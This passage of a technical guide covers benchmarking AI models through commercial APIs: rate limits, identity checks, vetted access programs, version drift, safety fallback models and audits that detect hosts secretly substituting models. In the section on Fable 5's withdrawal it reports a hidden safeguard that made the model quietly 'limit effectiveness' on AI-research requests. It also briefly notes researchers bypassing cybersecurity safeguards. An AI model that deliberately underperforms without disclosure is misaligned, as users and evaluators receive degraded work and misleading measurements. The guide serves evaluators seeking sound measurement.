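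The university group's airline bookings and similar tasks are unlikely to break any of these rules. If its 300 tasks include some on phishing or impersonation, the group should check each of those against all four usage policies and ask the providers in writing about doubtful cases. It should run the ordinary tasks first, so that a suspension does less damage.

If the group drops the risky tasks instead, it has to tell readers, because the omission can change the scores. Suppose it leaves out 40 of 300 tasks and a model passes 156 of the remaining 260, or 60%. If the model would have passed only ten of the missing tasks, its score on all 300 would have been 55%. That difference is larger than the 3.7-point gap the group's plan can detect between two models, so the choice of tasks could decide the ranking. The group should publish the number of tasks it left out, their subjects and the clause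 that led it to drop them.

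## Passing usage tiers, rate limits and identity checks

An evaluator with enough money and permission to test must still stay within the provider's rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given period. Providers usually set several limits at once, such as requests per minute, tokens per minute and requests per day, and a customer who reaches any of them has to slow down. An exam with many short questions may reach the request limit first, while agents usually reach the token limit first because they resend long transcripts.

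A rate limit can also apply over a shorter interval than the one stated. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that a limit of 60 requests per minute may be enforced as one request per second. A program that sends all 60 at once would get errors.

### How tiers rise

A customer's usage tier determines its limits. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, customers enter the Build tier after buying $5 of credit, Launch after $100 and Grow after $500. To reach the top tier of the Gemini API, customers must pay $1,000 and also wait 30 days from their first payment, according to Google's *Rate limits*. Google Cloud sells Gemini models separately and bases its tiers on spending over the past 30 days, so a group that stops spending can drop to a lower tier. Anthropic considers usage history and account standing, and may start new customers in an Evaluation tier with limits below its published ones.

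The table shows the lowest and highest standard paid tiers for each company's strongest models.

| Service | New customer | Established customer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra models | 1 million tokens per minute, $500 per month | 40 million tokens per minute, $200,000 per month |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 series | 500,000 input and 100,000 output tokens per minute, $500 per month | 4 million input and 800,000 output tokens per minute, $200,000 per month |
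| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon | Priority for 500,000 tokens per minute | Priority for 10 million tokens per minute, after spending over $50,000 in 30 days |
| Gemini API, all models together | Up to $10 per 10 minutes, $250 billing cap | Up to $200 per 10 minutes, billing cap of $20,000 or more |

Google Cloud lets customers exceed its listed usage figures when it has spare capacity, but does not guarantee even those amounts when demand is high. For the Gemini API, Google shows each model's token limits only in the customer's dashboard.

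These limits change often. An earlier version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed five paid tiers, starting at 500,000 tokens per minute. Google cut the Gemini API's second-tier spending limit from $200 per 10 minutes to $50. Evaluators should therefore save a dated copy of the limits along with the terms of service.

### How long the university group's run takes

The university group's original plan has 2,400 rollouts per model. At 480,000 input tokens each, that makes 1.15 billion input tokens per model. Dividing by the limit gives the shortest possible running time:

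| Input tokens per minute | Example of such a limit | Time for one model |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | GPT-5 for new customers before September 2025 | 27 days |
| 100,000 | Hypothetical | 8 days |
| 500,000 | Gemini 4 Argon, lowest tier | 38 hours |
| 1,000,000 | Astra, lowest paid tier | 19 hours |
| 2,000,000 | Gemini 4 Argon, third tier | 10 hours |
| 10,000,000 | Gemini 4 Argon, top standard tier | 2 hours |

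The GPT-5 figure comes from *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (Willison, 2025), which reports that OpenAI raised the limit to 500,000. The group's cheaper plan halves the number of attempts, which would halve all these times.

Caching shortens the run on Claude because Anthropic doesn't count text read from the cache toward the input limit. Each rollout sends 43,000 new tokens, so all 2,400 send about 103 million. If Fable 5.2 has the same limits as the rest of its series, a new customer could send that input in less than three and a half hours. But the model also writes 48 million output tokens, which take eight hours at 100,000 per minute. The output limit therefore determines how long the run takes, and more caching wouldn't shorten it.

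OpenAI estimates a request's tokens from its length, so the group should assume that cached text counts toward the limit. OpenAI counts either that estimate or the maximum answer length the customer has set, whichever is larger. If the group allowed Astra its full 128,000 output tokens, each call would use at least that much of the limit. At the lowest paid tier, the group could then make only about eight calls per minute, and its 48,000 calls would take more than four days instead of 19 hours. Lowering the maximum speeds up the run but may cut off long answers.

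It can take time to reach a high rate limit. OpenAI advises customers sending over a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. The group's run should take 29 minutes at a limit of 40 million tokens per minute, but about two and a quarter hours if it started at a million and followed this advice.

For a new customer, the monthly spending cap may matter more than any of these limits. Four attempts per task on Fable 5.2 cost about $1,580 with caching. At Anthropic's lowest standard tier, the group would reach its $500 monthly cap after about 380 of the 1,200 rollouts. Unless Anthropic raised the cap, the run would extend over four calendar months. On OpenAI's API, buying $500 of credit raises the cap to $200,000. A group that relies on free research credits may stay in a low tier, because OpenAI bases tiers on credit purchases.

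Anthropic and OpenAI apply rate limits to a whole organization, so other projects in the same laboratory can slow a benchmark run. Because Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 share one limit, comparing them takes about twice as long as testing one.

### How limits distort scores

Limits do more damage when the evaluator mistakes an API error for a wrong answer. Suppose the university group reaches its Anthropic spending cap after 380 of 1,200 rollouts, and its software keeps sending requests that all fail. If the model passed 60% of the first 380 rollouts and the grader counts the other 820 as failures, the published score is 19%.

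An evaluator would probably notice a drop that large. Occasional failures are harder to detect, and they affect long tasks most. If each call has a 0.5% chance of failing permanently, an error will interrupt about 10% of tasks with 20 calls and 39% of tasks with 100 calls. Models that work in many small steps will therefore lose more tasks than models that work in a few large ones.

Suppose half the tasks are short and half are long, and the model passes 80% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones. Without interruptions, it would score 60%. If 10% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones are interrupted, the score falls to 48% when the evaluator counts those tasks as failures. It rises to 64% when the evaluator leaves them out, because most of them are long tasks, which the model passes less often. Restarting interrupted tasks up to twice would leave only about 0.1% of the short tasks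 unfinished, but 6% of the long ones. Retrying the failed call and continuing from the same transcript is better, although a long wait may let the cache expire and raise the bill.

Careless retries can prolong the problem, since OpenAI counts failed requests toward the per-minute limit. If OpenAI's software library and the evaluator's own program each make six attempts, a single call could become 36 requests. The program also needs to check the details of each error, because code 429, which generally means "too many requests", can have different causes. At OpenAI it can mean that the customer's traffic rose too fast, at Google Cloud that demand is high, and at Anthropic that the customer has reached the monthly cap. Waiting a few minutes can solve the first two problems but not the third.

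Epoch AI found that faults at API providers were the largest source of errors in its evaluations. Besides the refused requests and missing answers described earlier, a few responses exceeded the ten-minute time limit, which is most likely when a model reasons at length about a hard question. Some providers allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Epoch AI had to exclude others from its test of OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B because they didn't allow the more than 32,000 tokens per answer that the model needed.

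Some faults produce no error message. When Epoch AI used gpt-oss through OpenRouter, one provider, Amazon Bedrock, didn't receive the correct reasoning effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator could easily have wrongly concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. New models can also have lower limits. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 2 million input tokens per minute for Claude Opus 5.5 but only a quarter as many for Fable. A tester with a deadline may drop a model that keeps returning errors without saying so, and the ranking then omits the model readers most wanted to know about.

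### What the log should record

A useful log lets readers separate the model's failures from the provider's. For each call, it should include:

- the time, the provider's request ID and the exact model and settings requested
- the number of fresh, cached and output tokens
- any error code and message, the number of retries and the total wait
- the remaining rate limit, which OpenAI and Anthropic return with each response
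- whether the answer ended normally, reached the length limit or timed out

The evaluator should log each task as passed, failed or unfinished. The paper should then report how many tasks the evaluator planned, finished and left out for each model, including models dropped before the end.

Readers can use those numbers to check how much the errors could affect a score. If a model passes 174 of 300 tasks and 12 remain unfinished, its score is between 58% and 62%. This 4-point range is wider than the group's 3.7-point threshold for telling two models apart, so the unfinished tasks could change the ranking.

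### Identity checks and regional bans

Some models and features are available only to customers who verify their identity. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires a physical government ID from a supported country and sometimes a selfie. Businesses may also have to provide registration papers. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check for certain capabilities. Both companies reject student cards, but students can use a passport instead.

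OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization, so a student who has verified a personal account can't also verify the laboratory's. OpenAI won't override a failed check or explain a specific decision, but customers keep any access they already have. A customer in the 2025 OpenAI forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken* couldn't verify a business account after using an ID for a personal one. The advice in the thread was to try another ID or wait 90 days. A few complaints aren't enough to establish how often this happens, but a 90-day wait would be too long for a timely test of a new model.

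Identity checks also prevent anonymous testing. An evaluator may want to stay anonymous to get the same service as other customers, because a company that knows who the evaluator is could give that account better service or watch it more closely.

A valid passport doesn't help researchers in countries where the provider doesn't sell its models. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by businesses from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate, so a commercial tester in Singapore with a Chinese parent company could lose access. Governments can also intervene, as the US government did with the export control directive described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

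### Vetted access for cybersecurity and biology

Tests of dangerous abilities often require more than a verified account. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent certain cybersecurity and biology requests to the older Opus 4.8. Approved groups could use Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards. Approved customers now get fewer refusals through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak program.

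| Program | What it unlocks | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Malware analysis and checks of software flaws | Individuals and organizations, including universities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and attack tools | Organizations |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical infrastructure | Organizations, with US government involvement in the review |
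| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models | Organizations and individuals aged 18 or over |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals of authorized attack work on more models, plus special cybersecurity models | Businesses and other organizations |
| OpenAI life sciences program | More detailed answers on biology with possible harmful uses | Selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements |
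| Anthropic life sciences program | Advanced biology research on Mythos 5.2 | Life sciences researchers |

An independent researcher can get only the lowest level of either cybersecurity program. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, but still keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model. An individual therefore can't measure how well that model attacks computer systems with those safeguards reduced.

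Anthropic's evidence requirements for Red Team Access cover companies' internal security teams, commercial testing firms and government teams. A university laboratory that measures AI models doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand is causing longer waits.

Vetted access also comes with technical conditions. Anthropic normally requires customers in its program to let it retain their data, so it may end up storing the secret questions an evaluator uses to test its models. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow the ordinary API keys that much benchmarking software uses.

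OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* directs applicants to their account representative, which excludes groups without one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life sciences researchers to apply, but that program would be a poor fit for a computer science group that wants to test biological risks.

If testers lack approval, a low score on a benchmark of dangerous abilities can mean that the model is weak or that its safeguards work well. The test still measures what an ordinary customer can get, but not what the model could do for an attacker who bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights. Even with approval, the model still refuses some requests, so the score is only a lower bound on its ability.

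Comparisons can be unfair when an evaluator has different levels of approval at different companies. A group with Defense Access at Anthropic and Daybreak Blue at OpenAI would test Opus 5.5 with reduced safeguards and GPT-6.2 Astra with standard ones. The evaluator also has to confirm that approval was active during the run. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard safeguards unless the request specifies Daybreak. Earlier models used the customer's highest available level by default. An old benchmark script could therefore make a newer model look less capable, so the log should include the access level for every request.

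Government testers can get access more easily. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* reports that OpenAI gave US and British government institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. A university usually has no such arrangement and would have to rely on the institutes' published findings.

### Which restrictions serve which purpose

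Providers give three main reasons for these restrictions: limited computing capacity, misuse and the copying of their models.

Rate limits ration scarce computing capacity. MindStudio, a software company, reports that Anthropic raised the entry-level limit for its Opus models from 30,000 to 500,000 input tokens per minute after gaining access to a large SpaceX computing center. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in early 2026. Identity checks don't add capacity, so providers can't justify them by scarcity.

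Identity checks and vetting are better suited than rate limits to preventing misuse. A rate limit can slow an automated attack, but it can't stop someone from getting a single dangerous answer. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect vetting to stop all misuse. The burden on legitimate users is also high. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates.

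Copying a model through its API takes many answers, so both kinds of restriction can help prevent it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* connects OpenAI's identity check to concerns about intellectual property theft, after an investigation into data extraction by a group linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Spending caps may do more than per-minute limits to stop a new account. At Fable 5.2's price, a $500 monthly cap allows at most 12.5 million output tokens, which a new customer could otherwise collect in about two hours. An organized copier could open many accounts under different names, while an honest university group would usually have only one.

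## Establishing which model version was tested

An evaluator may not be able to tell from a model's name which version produced the answers, because the provider can change the weights, settings, hidden instructions or filters during the run without changing the name.

### Names that move and models that disappear

An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a new version at any time. A snapshot is a version that the provider promises not to change. For example, OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias for the model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records three updates to it between June and October 2026, so evaluators who tested "chat-latest" in July and in November tested different models.

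Results from the same model alias can change greatly within months. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They ran 14 conversations through the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest" in October 2025 and compared them with another benchmark's August results for the same opening prompts. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behavior, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed. An older alias, for GPT-4o, behaved much the same in both months, so a difference in test procedure probably doesn't explain the change.

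A name without a date can also refer to a fixed snapshot. Starting with its 4.6 generation, Anthropic uses undated names for snapshots and promises not to update the weights or configuration behind them. Some of its older undated names are aliases, so an evaluator has to look up the rule for each model.

A change in the serving software can alter a model's results even when its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, fixed a fault in how they processed images three days later, and advised customers to rerun evaluations that used images. The fault affected any vision tests run during those three days, and testers would have to read the changelog to learn of it.

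Scaffolds can change too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic quietly changed its programming tool Claude Code earlier that year and developers complained of worse performance. An evaluator who uses a company's own tool as the scaffold should record the tool's version separately from the model's.

Providers eventually shut down model snapshots. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down o3 and the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December. Kirgis and colleagues had used that GPT-5 snapshot as their automatic grader, so after the shutdown nobody can repeat that grading through the standard API. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster timeline. Preview models may get only two weeks' notice, which is shorter than the wait for many research credits.

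### Apps, partner versions and cloud hosts

The model in a company's app may behave differently from the one it sells through the API. Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants copy messages by hand into the ChatGPT website and compared the replies with those from the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed more harmful behavior on the website, but the gap was smaller.

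OpenAI described the two API models as equivalents of the ones in ChatGPT. The exact ratios are uncertain because the study covered only 56 conversations and its two human graders agreed only moderately. But the study is still a good reason not to present an API score as a measurement of the app. ChatGPT also had a router that moved sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and researchers could not test the router at scale through the API.

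Some versions are available only to selected customers. At release, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Claude Fable 5, only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Cloud hosts can serve the same weights with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), TokenRhythm Technologies' study of methods for auditing hosts, examined services that offered two open-weight models through OpenRouter. It classed 26 as ordinary and set aside ten that stored the weights in a heavily compressed form, added their own instructions or ignored the customer's temperature setting. Even a model's own developer applied a penalty for repeating words.

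Unofficial resellers are a much greater risk. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to commercial models in places where the developers don't offer it. They found these services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals. On MedQA, a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers tested.

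Zhang and colleagues also checked 24 of the resellers' models with a program that identifies a model from its style of answering, and 11 failed. A failure is strong evidence of substitution but not proof, and the other 14 services may be better or worse. For a researcher in an unsupported country, an open-weight model on a disclosed host is a safer choice than a commercial model from a reseller, because the reseller may supply a different model from the one the researcher meant to test.

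### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Artificial Analysis, which had helped evaluate it before release, ranked it first on its Intelligence Index that day, nearly five points ahead of any other company's model.

Within two days, users found a safeguard that they couldn't have detected from the model's answers. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had set the model to identify requests about developing advanced AI and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Fortune reports that the policy was in the model's 319-page safety document. A benchmark of machine-learning research could have triggered the safeguard, and the evaluator would have recorded a weak answer as the model's best effort. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the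 safeguard visible.

On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

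The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same software flaws.

Customers had little warning that they would lose access to Fable 5. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes a script that sent the model a short greeting about once a minute. The last successful reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and the next request returned an error that recommended Opus 4.8. A benchmark program that followed the recommendation would have started testing another model.

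On 16 June Artificial Analysis published a new version of its index. Fable 5 was still first, with 60 points, and Opus 4.8 was second, with 56. Artificial Analysis made clear that no customer could use Fable 5 and named Opus 4.8 as the best available model. Outsiders still could not check the leading score. A ranking can reasonably keep a withdrawn model as a record of what is possible, but someone choosing a model needs a list without it.

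The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after more than 18 days.

Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, an automated system that detects potentially harmful requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. The model could therefore score differently on a coding benchmark in July than in early June, even if Anthropic kept its promise not to change the weights or configuration. An evaluator who had finished half a run before the withdrawal should have started again or reported the two halves separately.

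### When another model answers

The new classifier is part of a system called safety fallback, in which a second model answers requests that the first one's safeguards block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how it works on the API:

1. The customer sends a request to Fable 5 and either accepts Anthropic's choice of fallback model or lists up to three permitted ones.
2. A classifier checks the request and the answer for content such as computer attacks or dangerous biology.
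3. If it finds a problem, Fable 5 stops and the fallback model answers the request.
4. The response names the model that answered, and a separate record lists every attempt.

Customers have to turn this on. Otherwise they receive a refusal, which looks like a successful response with a special code and often no text. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the guide to Inspect, the British government's testing program, explains that an unhandled refusal typically scores zero, just like a real failure. Inspect can instead mark the task as an error or record the fallback.

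Inspect ignores the fallback setting when an evaluator uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, or sends requests in batches. A group that used batches to halve the cost of an exam could therefore record a lower score, because the flagged questions count as wrong. Amazon warns customers that Fable 5.1 refuses substantially more requests than earlier Claude models.

Once a fallback model has answered in a conversation, Anthropic can send later requests there straight to that model for about an hour. If a classifier flags the fifth of an agent's 20 calls, Opus 4.8 may handle the last 16. The later responses don't contain the usual marker of a switch, so the evaluator has to check the model name in each response.

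When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 in June, Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of the index tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it took over on 9% of the questions. Fable 5 officially scored 53%, but some of the answers came from Opus 4.8.

Simple arithmetic puts limits on Fable 5's own score. Out of every 100 questions, Opus answered nine and the two models together got 53 right. If Opus got all nine right, Fable got 44 of its 91 right, or 48%. If Opus got none right, Fable got 53 of 91, or 58%. For an overall score *S* and a share *f* of questions answered by another model, the named model's score on the rest lies between:

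*(S − f) / (1 − f)* and *S / (1 − f)*

The lower limit can't go below 0% or the upper limit above 100%. These limits cover only the questions that Fable 5 answered. If it had answered all 100, it could have scored from 44% to 62%. With fallback turned off and refusals counted as wrong, it would have scored between 44% and 53%.

The uncertainty is smaller in a comparison with Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 beat by about seven points. If Opus gave the same answers to the flagged questions in both runs, those questions contribute nothing to the gap, and Fable 5's lead on the other 91% was 7 / 0.91, or about 7.7 points. This calculation doesn't work for a comparison with another company's model. An evaluator with logs for each question can avoid the problem by calculating the two models' scores separately.

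Published fallback rates use different units. At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. That can't be compared with 8% of tasks, because a fallback model may write only a small part of a task or almost all of it. Artificial Analysis also reported that Fable 5 scored 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam in September, up from 53% in June. The rise could come from changed safeguards, a different test setup or chance, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

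### Rerunning a fixed set of prompts

Evaluators can look for unannounced changes to a model by rerunning a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. The prompts should be private and moderately hard, with clear right answers, and the settings should stay the same.

One check of 200 questions, with 500 input and 300 output tokens each, costs about $3.20 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. The university group could afford to check each model before, during and after its run.

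Suppose a model gets 80% of 200 prompts right in the first check and 70% in the second. The standard test divides the fall by its standard error, where *p* is the average of the two scores and *n* is the number of prompts:

*z = 0.10 / √(2p(1 − p) / n) = 0.10 / √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 2.3*

An unchanged model would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. The model has therefore probably changed, but the evaluator should repeat the check before announcing it. An evaluator who checks weekly at the 5% level can expect two or three false alarms a year. Small changes are also hard to detect. A fall from 80% to 78% would need more than 3,000 prompts to reach the same 5% level.

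Both checks use the same prompts, so the evaluator can learn more by counting the answers that changed. If 25 right answers became wrong and five wrong answers became right, *z* is 20 / √30, or 3.7, which is strong evidence of a change. If 50 became wrong and 30 became right, the total also fell by 20, but *z* is only 2.2.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, is the best-known study of this kind. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that a change in behavior isn't the same as a loss of ability. On an even mix of primes and composites, a model can score about 50% by giving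 the same answer every time, and that answer can change without any change in the model's ability at arithmetic.

The study found that GPT-4 had improved on some questions requiring several pieces of knowledge, and that GPT-3.5 had become much better at identifying prime numbers. Its broader conclusion, that a service can change a great deal in three months, is better supported than the claim that the models generally got worse.

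The same model version can give different answers to the same prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two rates from the 2023 study, 2.8% and 7.0%, for how often an answer changed when the same version was asked again. On 200 prompts, that would be about six or 14 changed answers. An evaluator should measure this rate by running the fixed set twice on the first day.

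The order in which the attempts are run can limit the damage from a change in model version. If the university group makes all four attempts at one task before starting the next, a change halfway through leaves it with half the tasks on each version. If it completes one pass through all 300 tasks before starting the second, every pass finished before the change is still usable.

### Comparing answers instead of scores

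A model's style, mistakes or willingness to help can change while its accuracy stays the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares the full text of answers, using several answers to each prompt from the service and from a reference, such as the evaluator's own copy of an open-weight model. For a closed model, the reference can be answers the evaluator saved earlier from the same service.

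The test measures how often two answers to the same prompt have the same character in the same position. Suppose two answers match in 30% of positions on average when they come from the same source, and in 20% when they come from different sources. The distance between the sources is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.20. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates the distance each time. If almost none of the shuffled distances are as large, the sources probably differ.

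With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included compressed weights and hidden watermarks in the text. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. The output of 11 services differed from that of the published weights, in some cases by as much as if the host had used another model. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, was among the hosts that passed every test, and the paper discloses this connection.

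A difference in text doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. In the Llama audit, the distance between two services' outputs was only moderately related to the gap in their programming scores.

A host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to detect. The October 2026 study of auditing methods simulated hosts that did this with 10% of requests. It adapted Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), and calibrated both to tolerate ordinary differences in settings. With 200 requests, neither adapted test detected any of the simulated hosts.

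The new method, also called *API-TAIL*, uses the evaluator's own copy of the model to calculate how surprising each returned answer is. It first adjusts for a temperature that would explain a shift in the whole batch, then counts the individual answers that still look out of place. At a 10% substitution rate, it detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 comparisons. But it completely missed one older Qwen model in long answers, even with 400 requests. It can't test closed models because the evaluator needs the weights.

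*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works for closed models. The evaluator gives the model five simple tasks, such as choosing a number from a list, and repeats each one 50 times. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the pattern of answers acts as a fingerprint. The evaluator compares it with a stored fingerprint from a trusted source and combines the evidence from the five tasks.

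| Method | Reference needed | Requests | API cost per audit | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Own copy of the model, or earlier answers | 200–250 | Under $1 | Median power of 77% against changed weights and watermarks |
| *API-TAIL* | Own copy of the model | 200 | Under $0.16 | At least 69% power in 13 of 16 comparisons with 10% substitution |
| Miao and colleagues | Fingerprint from a trusted source | 250 | $0.003–$0.048 | Over 99% correct decisions for four models when the host either used the right model or replaced it completely |

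The fingerprints can also help estimate how often a host uses a known substitute. If the advertised model returns the number 7 60% of the time and the substitute does so 20% of the time, a host that returns 7 52% of the time is probably using the substitute for about a fifth of requests, since (60 − 52) / (60 − 20) = 0.2. This assumes that the host chooses which requests to send to the substitute at random. The method wouldn't work for Anthropic's safety fallback, because a question about numbers is very unlikely to trigger a safety classifier.

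Changes in settings can also look like changes of model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested an audit that flagged 78% of substituted models and 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model had switched between minimum and high reasoning effort. An evaluator should therefore check the effort setting before accusing a host of substituting a model.

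An agent's choice of tools may be a more stable clue to which model is running than the wording of its answers. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses in a set of situations, and it detected a switch in all 630 pairs of models tested. If the provider returns log-probabilities, evaluators can also track those, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does.

The most practical plan for the university group is to save repeated answers to a few short prompts on the first day, along with its fixed set of scored questions. The group can then detect many changes to the model during the run. To detect a change made before the first day, it would need a trusted older reference.

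### What to record

Besides the details of each call, the log and the published paper should include:

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact name requested and the name in each response, and whether the provider calls it a snapshot or an alias |
| Dates | The first and last day of testing for each model, with the time of any interruption |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature, answer limit, system instructions and scaffold version |
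| Host | The company that received the requests and, if it passed them on, the company that ran the model |
| Fallback | Whether it was on, which models answered, and their share of tasks, calls and output tokens |
| Checks | The results of the fixed prompts before, during and after the run |

If a provider withdraws a model, the evaluator should also note which model, if any, replaced it. Greenberg Traurig gives companies similar advice for complying with export controls.

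If testers save the prompts and answers, others can repeat the grading after the snapshot is retired, though they can't run that snapshot again.

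## Measuring without log-probabilities or visible reasoning

Saved prompts and answers record only part of what a model does. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but the service returns only one token. Providers usually withhold these probabilities and the model's reasoning, so outside evaluators need slower or less certain ways to measure the same things.

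### Log-probability and perplexity

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

*log-probability = ln p(token | text so far)*

Suppose the text so far is "Every morning I drink", and the next three tokens are "green", "tea" and a period:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| green | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| tea | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| . | 0.50 | −0.693 |

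The log-probabilities add up to −2.303, which is the logarithm of 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.10. The model therefore gave this ending a 10% chance. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers take the average over all *N* tokens and reverse its sign:

*log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N*

*perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)*

Here the log-perplexity is 0.768 and the perplexity is 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A lower figure means better predictions. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as cross-entropy loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so AI researchers often call it "loss".

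### What evaluators use them for

On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can read the probability of each option instead of sampling an answer. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and the others have 30%, 20% and 10%, one request shows that the right answer is the most likely, and by how much. A single sampled answer would be wrong 60% of the time.

Log-probabilities can also show whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. They also help measure rare behavior. If the first token of a reply determines whether a model goes along with a fraud, one request can reveal a 0.01% chance that thousands of sampled replies might miss. Checking for small shifts in log-probabilities is also a cheap way to look for changes a provider has made to a model.

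Some tests for leaked benchmark questions also depend on log-probabilities. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in shuffled orders. A model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order.

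That test needs log-probabilities for text the evaluator supplies. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns them only for the tokens the model writes and a few likely alternatives to each. An evaluator could send the start of a text, adding one token per request, and look for the real next token among the alternatives. A 1,000-token text would take 1,000 requests and about 500,000 input tokens, and any token missing from the alternatives would still have no log-probability.

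### Which services still return them

| Service | Models | Log-probabilities | Alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off | Up to 20 |
| Google | Gemini 3 series | No | None |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user | Several |
| Anthropic | Claude | No | None |
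| Together, Fireworks | Open-weight models | Yes | Set by the customer |
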